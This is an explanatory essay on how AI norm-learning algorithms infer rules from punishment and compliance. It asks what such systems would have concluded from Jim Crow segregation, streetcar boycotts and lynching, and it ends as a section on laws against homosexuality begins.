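# What an AI that learns rules from punishment would have concluded from unjust laws

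## How does a machine learn rules from punishments?

A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a society expect one another to follow. Some norms are written laws that courts enforce. Others, such as tipping a waiter or keeping litter off the grass, exist only in how people behave and how they treat those who don't comply. A norm learner is an AI system that infers norms by watching how people behave and how others react. It relies mainly on sanctions, which are penalties that officials or private people impose in response to an act, such as an arrest, a fine, a beating, a dismissal, a boycott or a public shaming.

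Norm learners come out of research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies many programs or robots acting in one environment. A newcomer to such an environment cannot count on anyone to explain its rules. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* that some rules are implicit, rules change, newcomers and residents may lack a common vocabulary, and a resident may mislead the newcomer on purpose. Any machine that has to work among people faces the same difficulty. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe social norms as a promising target for aligning autonomous systems with the interests of society, even while those systems mainly serve their own users' goals.

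That hope depends on the norms being worth learning, and many have not been. In the American South, police arrested Black passengers for sitting in seats that the law kept for white ones. Many countries imprisoned men for having sex with other men. In India, members of higher castes beat or boycotted people from the lowest castes who drew water from wells they were forbidden to use. Under coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's, a married woman generally could not own property or sign a contract in her own name. A norm learner in any of these societies would have found rules and people who suffered for breaking them. No such machine existed then, so what it would have concluded depends partly on the history of who punished whom, how often, and for what, and partly on the arithmetic we assume the machine uses.

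### Three conclusions from one punishment

Suppose a norm learner watches a police officer arrest a bus passenger for sitting in a particular seat. It might conclude that sitting there breaks a rule and risks arrest, that people in this town approve of the rule, or that sitting there is wrong.

These conclusions need different evidence. The claim that a rule is in force is a prediction, which later arrests, or their absence, can support or refute. Approval depends on the attitudes of many people, most of whom were not on the bus and some of whom may keep quiet because they fear the same officer. Whether an act is wrong is a moral question that the number of arrests cannot settle, because picking pockets and sitting in the wrong seat can lead to equally many arrests.

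In everyday life, enforcement, agreement and conscience often occur together, so it is easy to infer one from another. When a passer-by scolds a litterer, the scolding is unpaid, takes some effort and risks a quarrel, so it is fairly good evidence that the passer-by minds litter. Definitions in the research literature start from cases like this. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu and colleagues define a social norm by a general agreement that people should behave in a certain way, a mechanism of enforcement, and some means by which the norm spreads. They also cite Tuomela's classification, which distinguishes rules that an authority imposes, norms that rest on mutual belief, and moral norms, which appeal to conscience. An observer can see enforcement but not agreement or conscience, and the algorithm described in the paper does not label the norms it finds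 as any of Tuomela's types.

### Finding the act behind a sanction

That algorithm runs in a simulated park, where software agents walk around a grid, eat, and sometimes drop litter. A few of them object to litter and yell at those who drop it. A newcomer sees the yelling without knowing what provoked it, and the algorithm has to infer the rule from the yelling.

The newcomer must first recognise when someone is being punished. It has a list of events that count as sanctions, such as yelling or a disapproving shake of the head, and it keeps a record of what it has seen over a limited period (the last 20 time steps in the main experiment). The designers assume that some other component can tell an angry yell from other noise. They concede that the method misses sanctions that arrive late, such as a speeding ticket that comes two days after the offence, and those that leave no visible trace,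 such as a quiet loss of reputation.

Whenever a sanction occurs, the algorithm extracts the last few events before it, typically three, as an episode. It then counts how many episodes contain each event. In an example from Savarimuthu and colleagues with ten episodes, eating and littering occur in all ten and walking occurs in four. With a threshold of 50%, eating and littering become candidate norms and walking does not. The algorithm applies the same threshold to sequences, since the real rule might forbid a combination. Eating followed by littering occurs in all ten episodes and littering followed by eating in five, so both also become candidate norms.

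Eating may be allowed here, but it becomes a candidate norm because it happened shortly before every yell, and counting alone cannot distinguish it from littering. So the newcomer asks a nearby agent whether each act is forbidden, and stores it as a norm if the answer is yes. It repeats the whole process at intervals and deletes a norm if it no longer finds sanctions for the act.

In one experiment, the park held 100 agents, of whom 50 did not litter, 46 did, and four did not litter and punished those who did. When newcomers could check candidate norms only with a punisher, every agent had identified the norm by time step 91. When they could ask anyone who already had the norm, this took only until step 7, because each agent that had learned the rule could confirm it to the next. Four punishers were enough to convince the whole population that the society had a norm against littering, although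 in the model punishers act on personal values that the others need not share. The agents were right to conclude that the rule was in force, but they would have had no basis for concluding that the population approved of it, since nearly half of them littered.

In a second experiment, punishers wandered among four separate societies. Those who objected to litter punished 25% of the littering they saw, while those who objected to eating punished only 5% of the eating. Agents still inferred the norm against eating, because the algorithm uses only the moments before a sanction and ignores the 95% of meals that went unpunished. It therefore learns a rule that officials rarely enforce much as it learns one they enforce every day, only more slowly.

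The kind of conclusion the algorithm reaches is clearest when punishers leave. In one of the four societies, the last punisher moved away at about step 463, and by step 560 both norms had disappeared from the agents' stores. Deleting them makes sense if the stores record which rules are in force. It would be a strange way to treat a belief about right and wrong, since littering does not become acceptable when the one person who objects to it moves to another park. Savarimuthu and colleagues also point out that a lack of sanctions is ambiguous, because sanctions stop both when the punishers leave and when everyone obeys. The algorithm deletes the norm in either case, and a newcomer who then breaks a rule that everyone else keeps will learn of it again through a fresh sanction.

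### Weighing punishment against impunity

A method that learns only from sanctions is therefore weak where people mostly comply, and it ignores violations that go unpunished. Cranefield and colleagues set out to use compliance and unpunished violations as evidence too. Their agents travel through a network of locations, and the candidate norms are rules about routes, such as "never visit location n" or "after visiting c, go directly to n". For each candidate, the learner tracks the odds of the norm, which is how many times more probable it is, given everything seen so far, that this rule exists than that no rule exists. Each new observation multiplies the odds by the probability of that observation if the norm exists, divided by its probability if there are no norms.

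For sanctions, three parameters fix that ratio. The detection rate, p_obs, is the probability that someone who could punish a violation notices it. The probability that such a person then does punish is p_sanc. And p_pun is the probability that a punishment follows any given step for reasons that have nothing to do with a norm. If the norm exists, a violation draws a sanction with probability

p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc

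and goes unpunished with probability

(1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc).

If there are no norms, the two probabilities are p_pun and 1 − p_pun. Steps that do not violate the candidate norm have the same probability under both hypotheses, so they do not affect this part of the calculation.

In an invented example, onlookers notice half of all violations (p_obs = 0.5) and punish 80% of those they notice (p_sanc = 0.8), while stray punishments follow 1% of steps (p_pun = 0.01).

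| What the learner sees | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if there are no norms | The odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation and a sanction | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.406 | 0.01 | 40.6 |
| A violation and no sanction | 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 | 0.99 | 0.6 |

Suppose the learner starts out sceptical, with odds of 1 to 100 that a rule exists, and then watches five people break it, three of whom suffer for it. Each punished violation multiplies the odds by 40.6, and each unpunished one lowers the odds by multiplying them by 0.6. The odds become 0.01 × 40.6³ × 0.6², or about 241 to 1 in favour of the rule, so the learner is nearly certain of it after five observations.

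At these settings, it takes more than seven unpunished violations to cancel a single punished one, so a rule keeps gaining credibility even if the authorities act on only one violation in eight. Below roughly that rate, the odds begin to fall. The break-even point depends on what the learner assumes about detection. If it assumes that onlookers notice only one violation in twenty, a punished violation multiplies the odds by about 5 and an unpunished one by 0.96, so it takes some 39 unpunished violations to cancel one punished one. Unpunished violations barely change the odds because this learner expects most violations to go unpunished. Cranefield and colleagues chose the other extreme in their own simulations, setting both p_obs and p_sanc at 0.99. There, one unpunished violation cuts the odds by a factor of 50, and the five observations above would leave them at less than 4 to 1. How a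 norm learner responds to a law that the police enforce only now and then therefore depends largely on a setting that its designers choose beforehand.

The remaining parameter, p_pun, matters most for unjust rules. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that people punish for bad reasons, including malice and offended personal values. Their model treats all such punishment as random noise, with the same small probability after every step, whoever takes it. The chance that three given steps are all punished by noise alone is then one in a million, so when sanctions keep following the same act, the no-norms hypothesis becomes very unlikely. If p_pun is raised from 0.01 to 0.1, the record of three punished and two unpunished violations leaves the odds at about 1 to 3 against the norm, so the parameter does protect against scattered spite. It doesn't protect against prejudice, because prejudiced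 people repeatedly punish the same kind of person for the same kind of act, and the model can treat a punishment only as noise or as evidence of a norm.

"Norm" is even the right answer if the question is whether a rule is in force. A town where every officer acts on the same prejudice does have a rule, and anyone who has to live there needs to know it. But the model has no third hypothesis, that the rule is in force because the punishers are unjust. Including it would require joint inference, which means estimating how wrong the act is and what motivates the punisher together. Cranefield and colleagues propose that future work give less weight to sanctions against agents with a good reputation and more to sanctions against untrustworthy ones. That could make this problem worse, because if a despised group already had a bad reputation, the learner would treat the punishment of its members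 as especially good evidence of a norm.

The second kind of evidence is the routes people avoid, which can be counted even when nobody is sanctioned. Suppose there are two equally good ways from home to market, one of them through a square that a suspected norm puts out of bounds, and the learner assumes that 70% of people decide to comply with any norm that exists. Each traveller who avoids the square multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.7, because without the norm there would be only an even chance of taking that route. Each traveller who crosses the square multiplies the odds by 0.3, before any sanction is counted. With this evidence included, the five violations in the example are no longer enough to establish the norm, since they leave the odds at 0.6 to 1. Ten people walking round the square then raise the odds to about 118 to 1. That result comes mostly from obedience, and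 the formula has no term for why people obey, so a traveller who goes round out of terror counts the same as one who does so out of conviction.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 locations and averaged the results over 50 runs. After 20 observations, with violations at 1%, about 65% of the plans the learner treated as permissible complied with the true norms, and it recognised about 96% of all compliant plans. With violations at 60%, the figures were still 62% and 81%. Two earlier methods, one of them Savarimuthu's data mining, recognised almost none of the compliant plans after the same 20 observations, because they inferred so many prohibitions that almost nothing remained allowed. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours their method, because the test norms took the form of rule it was built to find.

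Both measures concern whether the learner's conduct fits the rules, not whether anyone approves of them. The learner in these tests also leaned towards obedience by design. It followed a fixed number of the most likely norms even when the odds were against a norm existing, which the paper calls acting conservatively. In a park, that means taking a detour, but in a segregated town a machine with this policy would obey colour lines that might not exist.

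### Rules without a point

Simulations of foraging agents suggest that a harmful or senseless rule is no harder to learn than a useful one, even though the useful rule has real benefits. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how an apparently pointless rule affects a group that is still learning to follow and enforce rules at all.

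The agents in these experiments live on berries, and one kind of berry is poisonous. The poison acts late, so an agent that falls ill has trouble tracing the illness to something it ate much earlier, which computer scientists call a credit-assignment problem. If other agents punish anyone who eats the poisonous berry, the punishment comes promptly, and agents learn to avoid the berry without working out what it does to them. The experimenters then added a second taboo, a "silly rule" against eating a harmless berry. Groups with both taboos learned to punish violations and respect taboos faster and more stably than groups with only the useful one, and they did better during the middle stages of learning. According to Köster and colleagues, the benefit is indirect, because pointless rules help agents learn how to enforce and comply with norms in general.

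The agents learn the silly rule as readily as the sensible one because they learn from punishment, and violations of both rules are punished the same way. The poison taboo is worth having because the poison harms health, but that harm plays almost no part in how an agent learns the taboo. The Bayesian formula likewise has terms for detection, willingness to punish and noise, but none for harm, so a punished violation multiplies the odds by 40.6 whether the violator poisoned a well or wore the wrong hat.

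This applies only partly to unjust rules. The forbidden berry in the experiment is harmless, and avoiding it does no harm beyond a missed meal. A rule that keeps some people away from a well, a school or a court is pointless in a different sense, because it does those people great harm and may benefit others. The simulations don't suggest that such a rule benefits the group, but they do suggest that a machine would have no special trouble learning it.

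### Punishment without approval

The systems described so far do not account for approval. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines it as choosing not to punish. The agents can zap one another with a beam. Zapping an agent within range counts as disapproval, and not zapping it counts as approval. The researchers compare this to driving, where a driver approves of a neighbouring car at every moment they could honk at it and don't. This is a defensible simplification in a model, but it is a very large assumption about people, because bystanders also hold back from punishing out of indifference, fatigue or fear, among other reasons.

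Every agent receives a record of all zaps and all missed chances to zap. It uses this record to train a classifier, a small neural network that takes an observation of another agent and predicts whether the group would disapprove of that agent. What counts as a transgression depends entirely on what the group has punished before, and Vinitsky and colleagues state that nothing the agents do is objectively right or wrong.

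The training method makes the classifier more likely to find transgressions. Punishments are rare, so each round of training draws up to 32 punished cases and 1,024 unpunished ones, then gives the two groups equal total weight. As a result, the classifier labels a type of agent as disapproved once other agents zap it more often than average. In a hypothetical case where agents zap at 1% of all opportunities but in 3% of their encounters with grey agents, the classifier would label grey agents as disapproved, even though 97% of those encounters involved no zap.

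The classifier receives only a single image, so it relies on an agent's colour. In these games, colour reflects what an agent last did. For example, an agent that plants a red berry turns red, and one that eats may turn grey. Colour is therefore a fair stand-in for conduct, but the classifier would learn just as easily to label a colour that agents were born with as disapproved, so long as the others zapped agents of that colour more.

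The classifier also can't distinguish zaps meant as punishment from zaps made for selfish reasons. Agents in these games sometimes zap a rival to get to a berry first, and these zaps are recorded as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that some of the first patterns the classifier learned came from such zaps, for example a pattern of zapping whoever might compete for a visible berry. Agents can therefore come to enforce a norm that began as self-interested behavior.

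The berry-planting game gives the clearest evidence that agents can use punishment to enforce a rule none of them prefers. Sixteen agents can replant patches in red, green or blue, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if it settles on one. Half of the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, so nobody prefers blue. Groups with the norm-learning component converged more strongly on a dominant colour and earned more overall than groups without it, but in some runs that colour was blue. If the agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those who do not work, the classifiers learn the pattern, the agents enforce it, and the rule becomes stable. An outsider who inferred from the zapping that the agents preferred blue would be wrong about all of them.

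These agents also join in the punishment once they have learned whom their neighbours punish. Each receives a bonus for zapping anyone its classifier marks as a transgressor and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping anyone else. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might lead the architecture to select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, but they consider this an advantage for social scientists who want to model real societies. The classifier stops learning after 50 million steps. When the researchers let it continue, the group's gains soon decayed, possibly because a behaviour that punishment has stamped out no longer supplies examples to learn from. Stopping the learning avoids this decay, but it also preserves the group's rules as they stood at that point.

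### Rules inferred without punishment

A machine can also learn rules without punishment. Oldenburg and Tan built agents that infer rules by watching others act against their own apparent interest. In their simulated world apples are food, so an agent that walks past ripe apples gives up a meal. If it leaves apples alone only in another agent's territory, a rule against taking them there explains the pattern better than chance does. The learner assigns a probability to each of many possible prohibitions and obligations, and updates these probabilities after every move it sees. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that all the other agents know the rules for certain and plan accordingly. Oldenburg and Tan admit this may be inaccurate, since the others may be guessing too.

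According to the paper, this way of learning needed orders of magnitude less experience than learning from sanctions by trial and error. It also let rules outlast the agents who had started with them, because newcomers inferred the rules from how experienced agents behaved, obeyed them, and so provided evidence for the next newcomers. An agent didn't have to think a rule was good, as long as it believed the rule existed and had some reason to comply.

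Something like wrongness enters through the agent's reason to comply, which does not come from observation. Oldenburg and Tan give each agent a built-in penalty for violating any norm it believes to be real, much like the bonus they give agents for zapping transgressors. They describe the penalty as an intrinsic motivation. The designers choose its size, and if they set it to zero, the agent would still infer rules exactly as before, but as an outside observer with no stake in the practices. This is one of the two points of view on rules that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished.

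These agents frame their hypotheses in a richer language than the one Cranefield and colleagues used. It can express status rules, which the historical cases require. The demands of a status rule depend on who a person is, not only on what the person does. Agents in the apple world have three visibly different appearances, which mark their roles. One possible obligation is that agents with the cleaner's appearance must clean the river within 20 time steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Another requires others to pay the cleaner. A learner that sees agents of one appearance leave the apples to clean the river, while the rest go on eating, is seeing the kind of sacrifice from which the method infers a duty.

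## What would it have concluded from racial segregation in the American South?

From the 1890s until the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Jim Crow laws across the American South separated Black people from white people in schools, trains, hospitals, theatres and most other public places. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, reasoning that separate facilities could still be equal.

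A norm learner in a Southern town would have seen the effects of these laws without reading them. The Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Example Segregation Laws* shows that in Birmingham, Alabama, a restaurant could serve both races in one room only if a solid partition at least seven feet high divided it, and that it was illegal for a Black and a white person to play checkers together. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Lynching in America* reports that South Carolina required circuses to keep separate entrances and ticket booths. The learner would also have seen arrests. In March 1901, Atlanta police arrested a white woman and a Black man because two officers claimed to have seen them walking and talking together.

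Economic punishments were harder to spot. A white employer could dismiss a Black worker who had offended him, a landlord could evict a tenant, and a shopkeeper could withdraw the credit that a farm family lived on until harvest. Each of these would look like ordinary business to a stranger. A learner that recognises sanctions from a fixed list of signals, such as a shout or an arrest, would miss most of them and so underestimate how severe the punishment for a violation could be.

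### Counting the lynchings

The harshest punishment was lynching, or killing by a mob. *Lynchings* (2020), a tally by Tuskegee Institute, a historically Black college in Alabama, lists 4,743 victims across the United States from 1882 to 1968, of whom 3,446 were Black and 1,297 white. The Equal Justice Initiative counts 4,084 "racial terror lynchings" in twelve Southern states from 1877 to 1950, and more than 300 in other states. Its Southern count includes more killings of Black people than Tuskegee's, which adds up to 3,171 Black victims in the same twelve states.

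The gap has several causes. The Equal Justice Initiative's count starts five years earlier, and its researchers searched court records and Black newspapers and interviewed victims' descendants. Tuskegee's figures go back to Monroe Work, who began compiling reports as early as 1910. Before him, according to Monroe Work Today, only the Chicago Tribune had regularly kept a national tally. The two counts also define lynching differently. Activists at Tuskegee agreed on a definition in 1940, reproduced by Monroe Work Today, that covers any illegal killing by a group of three or more acting under the pretext of service to justice, race or tradition. The Equal Justice Initiative leaves out killings that followed some form of criminal trial, racial killings that the authorities prosecuted, and mob violence against white people that carried no threat of terror.

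A learner's conclusions about lynching would have depended on when it started watching. Tuskegee recorded 1,111 Black victims in the 1890s and nine from 1950 to 1964. A learner switched on in Montgomery in 1955, with a memory of a few months, would probably have recorded no lynchings, although the people it watched had grown up with them.

It would also have had trouble working out what the killings punished. Tuskegee lists the alleged cause of each: 41% were for homicide, 25% for rape or attempted rape, and less than 2% (85 cases) for "insult to white person". A learner that accepted these labels would have classified most lynchings as rough punishment for violent crime, and would have learned rules against murder and rape that it could have learned anywhere. The Equal Justice Initiative gives good reasons to distrust the labels. Southern courts were able and eager to punish Black defendants,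 mobs rarely killed white people for the same alleged offences, and many victims were accused of only a minor breach of racial etiquette, not a crime. In Chattanooga in 1906, a mob hanged Edward Johnson, a Black man convicted of rape, after the Supreme Court had stayed his execution. He was cleared nearly a century later.

The killers' impunity is also evidence, because each unpunished violation makes it less likely, in the odds calculation, that a rule is in force. Lynch mobs broke the law against murder thousands of times. The Equal Justice Initiative writes that the perpetrators were never held accountable, which is partly true by definition, since the organization excludes cases that led to prosecution. But prosecutions were rare, and a learner that kept track of race would have concluded that the rule against murder did not protect Black people from white mobs. That conclusion was mostly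 correct as a prediction of what the authorities would do.

### A seat on a Montgomery bus

Bus seating was a more routine matter. In *Browder v. Gayle*, federal judge Rives (1956) reproduces the Montgomery ordinance and the state statutes behind it. The city required bus companies to have their drivers separate passengers by race, and it gave drivers the powers of a police officer for that purpose. A passenger who refused a driver's request to take a vacant seat in the section for their race committed an offence. Under state law the driver could also refuse to carry the passenger any further, and a court could impose a fine of up to $500.

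Drivers decided where the white section ended because the ordinance did not fix a row, so a seat permitted at one stop could be forbidden at the next. In March 1955, police arrested Claudette Colvin, a 15-year-old schoolgirl, for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. On 1 December they arrested Rosa Parks, a seamstress, for a similar refusal. According to the Montgomery Advertiser, the police court fined Parks $10 and costs four days later, in a hearing that took about five minutes.

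Two arrests in a year may be enough evidence for a learner, because the odds method needs very little. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) applies the same formula outside simulations, to a large collection of recorded political events.

This calculation uses the settings from the earlier invented example, including the assumption that 70% of people comply with any rule that exists. It also assumes that front and back seats are equally attractive, and it simplifies the rule to "Black passengers may not sit in front". Seeing a Black passenger sit in front and be arrested multiplies the learner's odds that the rule exists by about 12 (0.3 for the choice of seat times 40.6 for the arrest). Seeing one walk past empty front seats to the back multiplies those odds by 1.7. The last column of the table shows the results when the learner considers only rules that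 apply to everyone.

| Evidence so far | Odds that Black passengers may not sit in front | Odds that nobody may sit in front |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Two Black passengers arrested in front seats | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Ten more Black passengers sit at the back | 300 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| Ten white passengers sit in front undisturbed | 300 to 1 | 1 to 94,000 |

The arrests alone leave the learner close to undecided, but adding ten uneventful rides makes it nearly certain. It could reach the same conclusion without the arrests, because twenty Black passengers choosing the back would be enough to raise the odds to about 400 to 1.

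The last column matters because Cranefield and colleagues' candidate norms apply to every traveller alike. A learner restricted to them would have observed white passengers sitting in front all day, concluded that no rule existed, and treated Parks's arrest as stray punishment. To find a rule based on status, a machine needs hypotheses that include status. Hiding race from the machine to make it fair would have left it unable to detect segregation.

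### Obedience out of fear

Most of the learner's certainty about the buses comes from seeing passengers obey. People also infer rules from compliance. In experiments reported in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants thought a rule against littering was more likely to exist after they saw someone comply with it or enforce it, and less likely after they saw someone violate it. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a rule exists. The mistake is to go on to infer that passengers who keep to the back accept that they belong there.

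The formula has no safeguard against this step, partly because it ignores how severe a punishment is. Cranefield and colleagues represent every sanction by a single symbol, so a scowl and a killing have the same effect on the odds. But a one-in-a-thousand risk of a scowl deters almost nobody, while the same risk of death can keep a town's Black residents at the back of the bus. Harsher penalties leave fewer violations to punish, which makes the record look more like that of a community that fully agrees with the rule.

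Observers made this mistake in Richmond, Virginia, where the streetcar company began segregating its cars in April 1904. Meier and Rudwick (1973), in *Negro Boycotts of Segregated Streetcars in Virginia, 1904-1907*, report that Black passengers almost always obeyed the new seating rules. In the first six weeks the police arrested only one, a visitor from New York. On 20 May the Richmond News Leader, a white daily, concluded that Black residents had to all appearances "quietly acquiesced".

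Black residents had not accepted segregated seating. John Mitchell Jr., who edited the Richmond Planet, a Black weekly, was leading a boycott of the cars. He told anyone who boarded to obey the law and sit in the rear, because he suspected that enemies of his race wanted to provoke resistance and then use the state's armed power to "slaughter" them. Many Black residents were already afraid of the conductors, who now had police powers and the right to carry guns. Even the Baptist ministers who refused to back the boycott and advised patience wrote to the daily papers that this did not put them "in any way in accord with this change". W. P. Burrell, another churchman, had sat on the committee that met the company, and he told a protest meeting that he had believed the law left the company no choice. Once he learned that the law made segregation optional, he urged people to walk.

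Someone watching the cars could not have distinguished Mitchell's readers from passengers who were content with segregation. In the Montgomery case, Rives found a constitutional difference between following a custom voluntarily and having it enforced by law. To apply that distinction, a learner would have to see what people did once nobody could punish them.

### The people who walked

Black residents of many Southern cities boycotted segregated streetcars decades before the Montgomery boycott of 1955. UNC Press' *A civil rights movement in an earlier generation*, about a book by the historian Blair Kelley, dates the earlier movement to 1900–1907 and places it in twenty-five cities. In Little Rock, Pine Bluff and Hot Springs, Black patronage fell by as much as 90%, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Streetcar Segregation Act of 1903*.

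A learner that studied only passengers would have had no data on these people. One that studied all travellers would have done worse, because it would have mistaken their protest for obedience. Suppose it considers the rule "Black people may not ride streetcars", which no city had passed, and assumes that people would otherwise be equally likely to ride or walk. At the settings used above, each walker multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.7, and each undisturbed rider multiplies them by 0.18. If nine in ten people walk, every ten travellers multiply those odds by about 21.

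Black people did, in a sense, make such a rule. Members of Little Rock's "We Walk" league reportedly resolved to fine any member found on a streetcar, with each ride a separate offence. The learner would have been right that riding could bring a penalty, but it would have badly misunderstood the penalty unless it recorded who imposed it and asked what they wanted.

Richmond's newspapers disagreed about how many people took part. The Planet estimated 80 to 90% of Black residents, though Mitchell had an interest in a high number. The News Leader reported "only a small percentage" walking, but also reported that day that white people were sitting in the rear of many cars that had no Black passengers. That fits the Planet's estimate better than the News Leader's. The company went bankrupt during the summer, which the Black press attributed to the boycott.

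White newspapers elsewhere often printed less than that. The daily papers in Memphis and Atlanta did not mention the boycotts in their own cities, according to a passage by Meier and Rudwick quoted by the Library of Virginia. A learner trained on newspaper archives would have the same gap. When reports did appear, their framing could mislead. The Alabama Department of Archives and History's *Cars Not Boycotted* summarises a 1900 article from Montgomery that denied there was any organised boycott but reported that most Black preachers had advised their congregations to walk.

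Montgomery's boycott lasted from 1900 to 1902, when the streetcar company suspended enforcement of segregation, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *The 1900-1902 Montgomery Streetcar Boycott*. The city brought segregation back with a new ordinance in 1906. Most of the other boycotts collapsed sooner, and Meier and Rudwick think their failure was probably inevitable, given how far white opinion in the North had moved towards Southern views. Passengers who had spent months walking to work in protest returned to the cars and sat where conductors put them, so their behaviour was once more evidence for the rule.

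### Companies that did not want the rule

In *The Political Economy of Segregation* (1986), the economist Jennifer Roback examined the introduction of streetcar segregation in several Southern cities. She concluded that the laws forced streetcar companies to do something new, whereas some historians had thought the laws wrote down existing custom. The companies had not initiated segregation, and some of them fought it. But a learner would naturally have counted the company among the rule's supporters, because the conductor who ordered a passenger to the back was its employee.

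The streetcar companies opposed segregation for financial reasons. It was difficult to enforce, might require extra cars and drove away paying customers. In Montgomery the company lost 25% of its business to the boycott by one report and 47% by another. Roback trusts the lower figure more, since it comes from a white newspaper with no reason to exaggerate the company's troubles. The Memphis company "contested bitterly", in Roback's words, and the Houston company petitioned the city council for repeal, according to an extract from her article published by Econlib (2018). The companies gave in when government pressure made defiance more expensive than compliance.

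Montgomery applied that pressure in public. When the city passed its new ordinance in 1906, the Montgomery Traction Company refused to run separate cars because they would be unprofitable. According to the Alabama Department of Archives and History, the authorities stopped every streetcar in the central square on 23 November and arrested the conductors and motormen. The company got the cars moving again after two hours with a thirty-day injunction. A learner in the square that day could have discovered that the people enforcing the rule were themselves acting under threat, whereas on an ordinary day it would have seen only a conductor giving orders.

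Roback's evidence is limited, because few systematic records of streetcar operations survive and she worked mainly from newspaper accounts. Richmond is also an awkward case for her finding, since Virginia's 1904 law only allowed companies to segregate, and the Virginia Passenger and Power Company chose to do so. Its manager claimed he was trying to prevent a harsher law that would have required all-Black cars, but Meier and Rudwick consider the real motive unclear. Commercial resistance shows only that company managers would have preferred to do without segregation, not that they thought it unjust, but that is enough to make their enforcement poor evidence of approval.

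### White passengers who broke the rule

In Richmond, most of the people who violated the seating rules were white. Many sat where they liked and resented conductors who told them to move forward. AlabamaMosaic's *Separation of Races* (1902) summarises a report from Alabama in which conductors described white passengers as their only trouble. The conductors made no arrests, because each passenger moved after some protest. The Alabama Department of Archives and History's *Separation Law Ignored* summarises an article in which the head of Mobile's streetcar company complained that white passengers would not obey the law. He gave this as his reason for letting Black passengers sit wherever they pleased.

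White violators sometimes faced arrest too. Black Virginia's *A Word about the Street Cars* (1906) reproduces a Richmond article that describes the law as a burden on passengers of both races. Arrests of white passengers would have led the learner to revise its rule from "Black passengers must sit at the back" to "each race must sit in its own section". The revised rule is closer to the text of the ordinances, and it sounds impartial. A learner that also considered whether the punishers were prejudiced would have counted each of these arrests as evidence against that hypothesis, since spite towards Black people does not obviously explain the arrest of a white man.

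Other details show that this would be misleading. Obeying meant moving to the front for white passengers and to the back for Black passengers. Montgomery's ordinance also allowed Black nurses to sit among white passengers if they were looking after white children or sick white people. This exception would have defeated the purpose of keeping the races physically apart, but it makes sense if the purpose was to keep Black people subordinate, because a servant at work already was.

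The white woman whom Atlanta police arrested in 1901 was furious, but she did not criticise the law. She told the press that the officer's suggestion was an insult to "a southern born woman", since she would never keep company with a Black man. She may have meant it, or may have been protecting her reputation. Either way, a sanction record does not capture whether someone who suffers under a rule publicly defends it, or whether someone who obeys a rule hates it.

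### Right about the rule, wrong about the people

The learner would have judged correctly whether the rule was in force, provided that it kept each city's record separate and up to date. Montgomery had a seating rule in 1901, but by 1903 the streetcar company had stopped enforcing it. A learner that deleted the rule then would have needed to learn it again after 1906.

If the AI had concluded that people approved of the rule, it would have been wrong about most of the Black people the rule targeted, who made up about 46% of Georgia's population in 1876. White Southerners' conduct supports the more limited claim that many of them wanted the rule applied to others but disliked having it applied to themselves. Other evidence would be needed to show what they privately thought of segregation.

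The history of the cars gives a reason to reject altogether the inference that sitting in the forbidden seats was wrong because it was punished. The Planet pointed out that Black and white people in Richmond had ridden together for forty years. If punishment showed an act to be wrong, sitting beside a passenger of another race became wrong there on 20 April 1904, when the company's new rules took effect. Nothing about the act or its consequences had changed that morning, but a machine with a built-in penalty for violating norms would have started to avoid it anyway.

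It is harder to say how reliably punishment followed violations, because nobody counted the violations. A Black passenger who openly refused an order ran a high risk of arrest, but few refused, and most incidents probably ended when the passenger moved. Rives noted that each of the four women who sued Montgomery had either been made to comply or been arrested and fined. White passengers who protested often went unpunished. Courts could also block punishment. Roback notes that in Augusta, Georgia, in 1900, a city judge threw out a streetcar case because he had no authority to enforce the state law involved. Lynching was unreliable in a more frightening sense, because a Black person who kept every rule could still be lynched.

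Arrests became common only when large numbers of people deliberately broke the rules. The Civil Rights Movement Archive estimates that tens of thousands of people, most of them Black and some white, went to jail for violating segregation laws during the civil rights movement. In the odds formula, each of those arrests counts in favour of the norm. A learner that relied on them would have been most confident that segregation was a norm while mass defiance was bringing it to an end.

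## What would it have concluded from laws against homosexuality?

Laws against homosexuality mostly concerned acts that only the participants witnessed, so an AI that learns rules from punishment would have missed nearly all the violations and many of the punishments. Segregation on buses was easier to observe, because anyone on board could see who sat where and whom the police arrested.

England made sodomy a secular crime in 1533 and punished it with death. Parliament replaced the death penalty with a maximum of life imprisonment in 1861. In 1885 it added the offence of "gross indecency", which covered any other sexual act between men, in public or private (Lafitte, 1958, *Homosexuality and the Law*). English law did not mention consensual sex between women. In Germany, Paragraph 175 of the criminal code punished sex between men with prison from 1871. The Nazis made it much harsher in 1935,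 and West Germany's constitutional court upheld it in 1957. Until 1961 every American state had a law against sodomy.

### How often punishment followed

In England and Wales, the police knew of 622 cases of buggery, gross indecency and indecent assault in 1931 and 6,644 in 1955, and prosecutions rose from 390 to 2,504. These figures come from *Wolfenden’s Witnesses*, the historian Lewis's edition of the evidence given to a government committee on homosexual offences and prostitution. The committee sat from 1954 under John Wolfenden. Its conclusions, published in September 1957 as the Wolfenden Report, recommended that private sex between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime.

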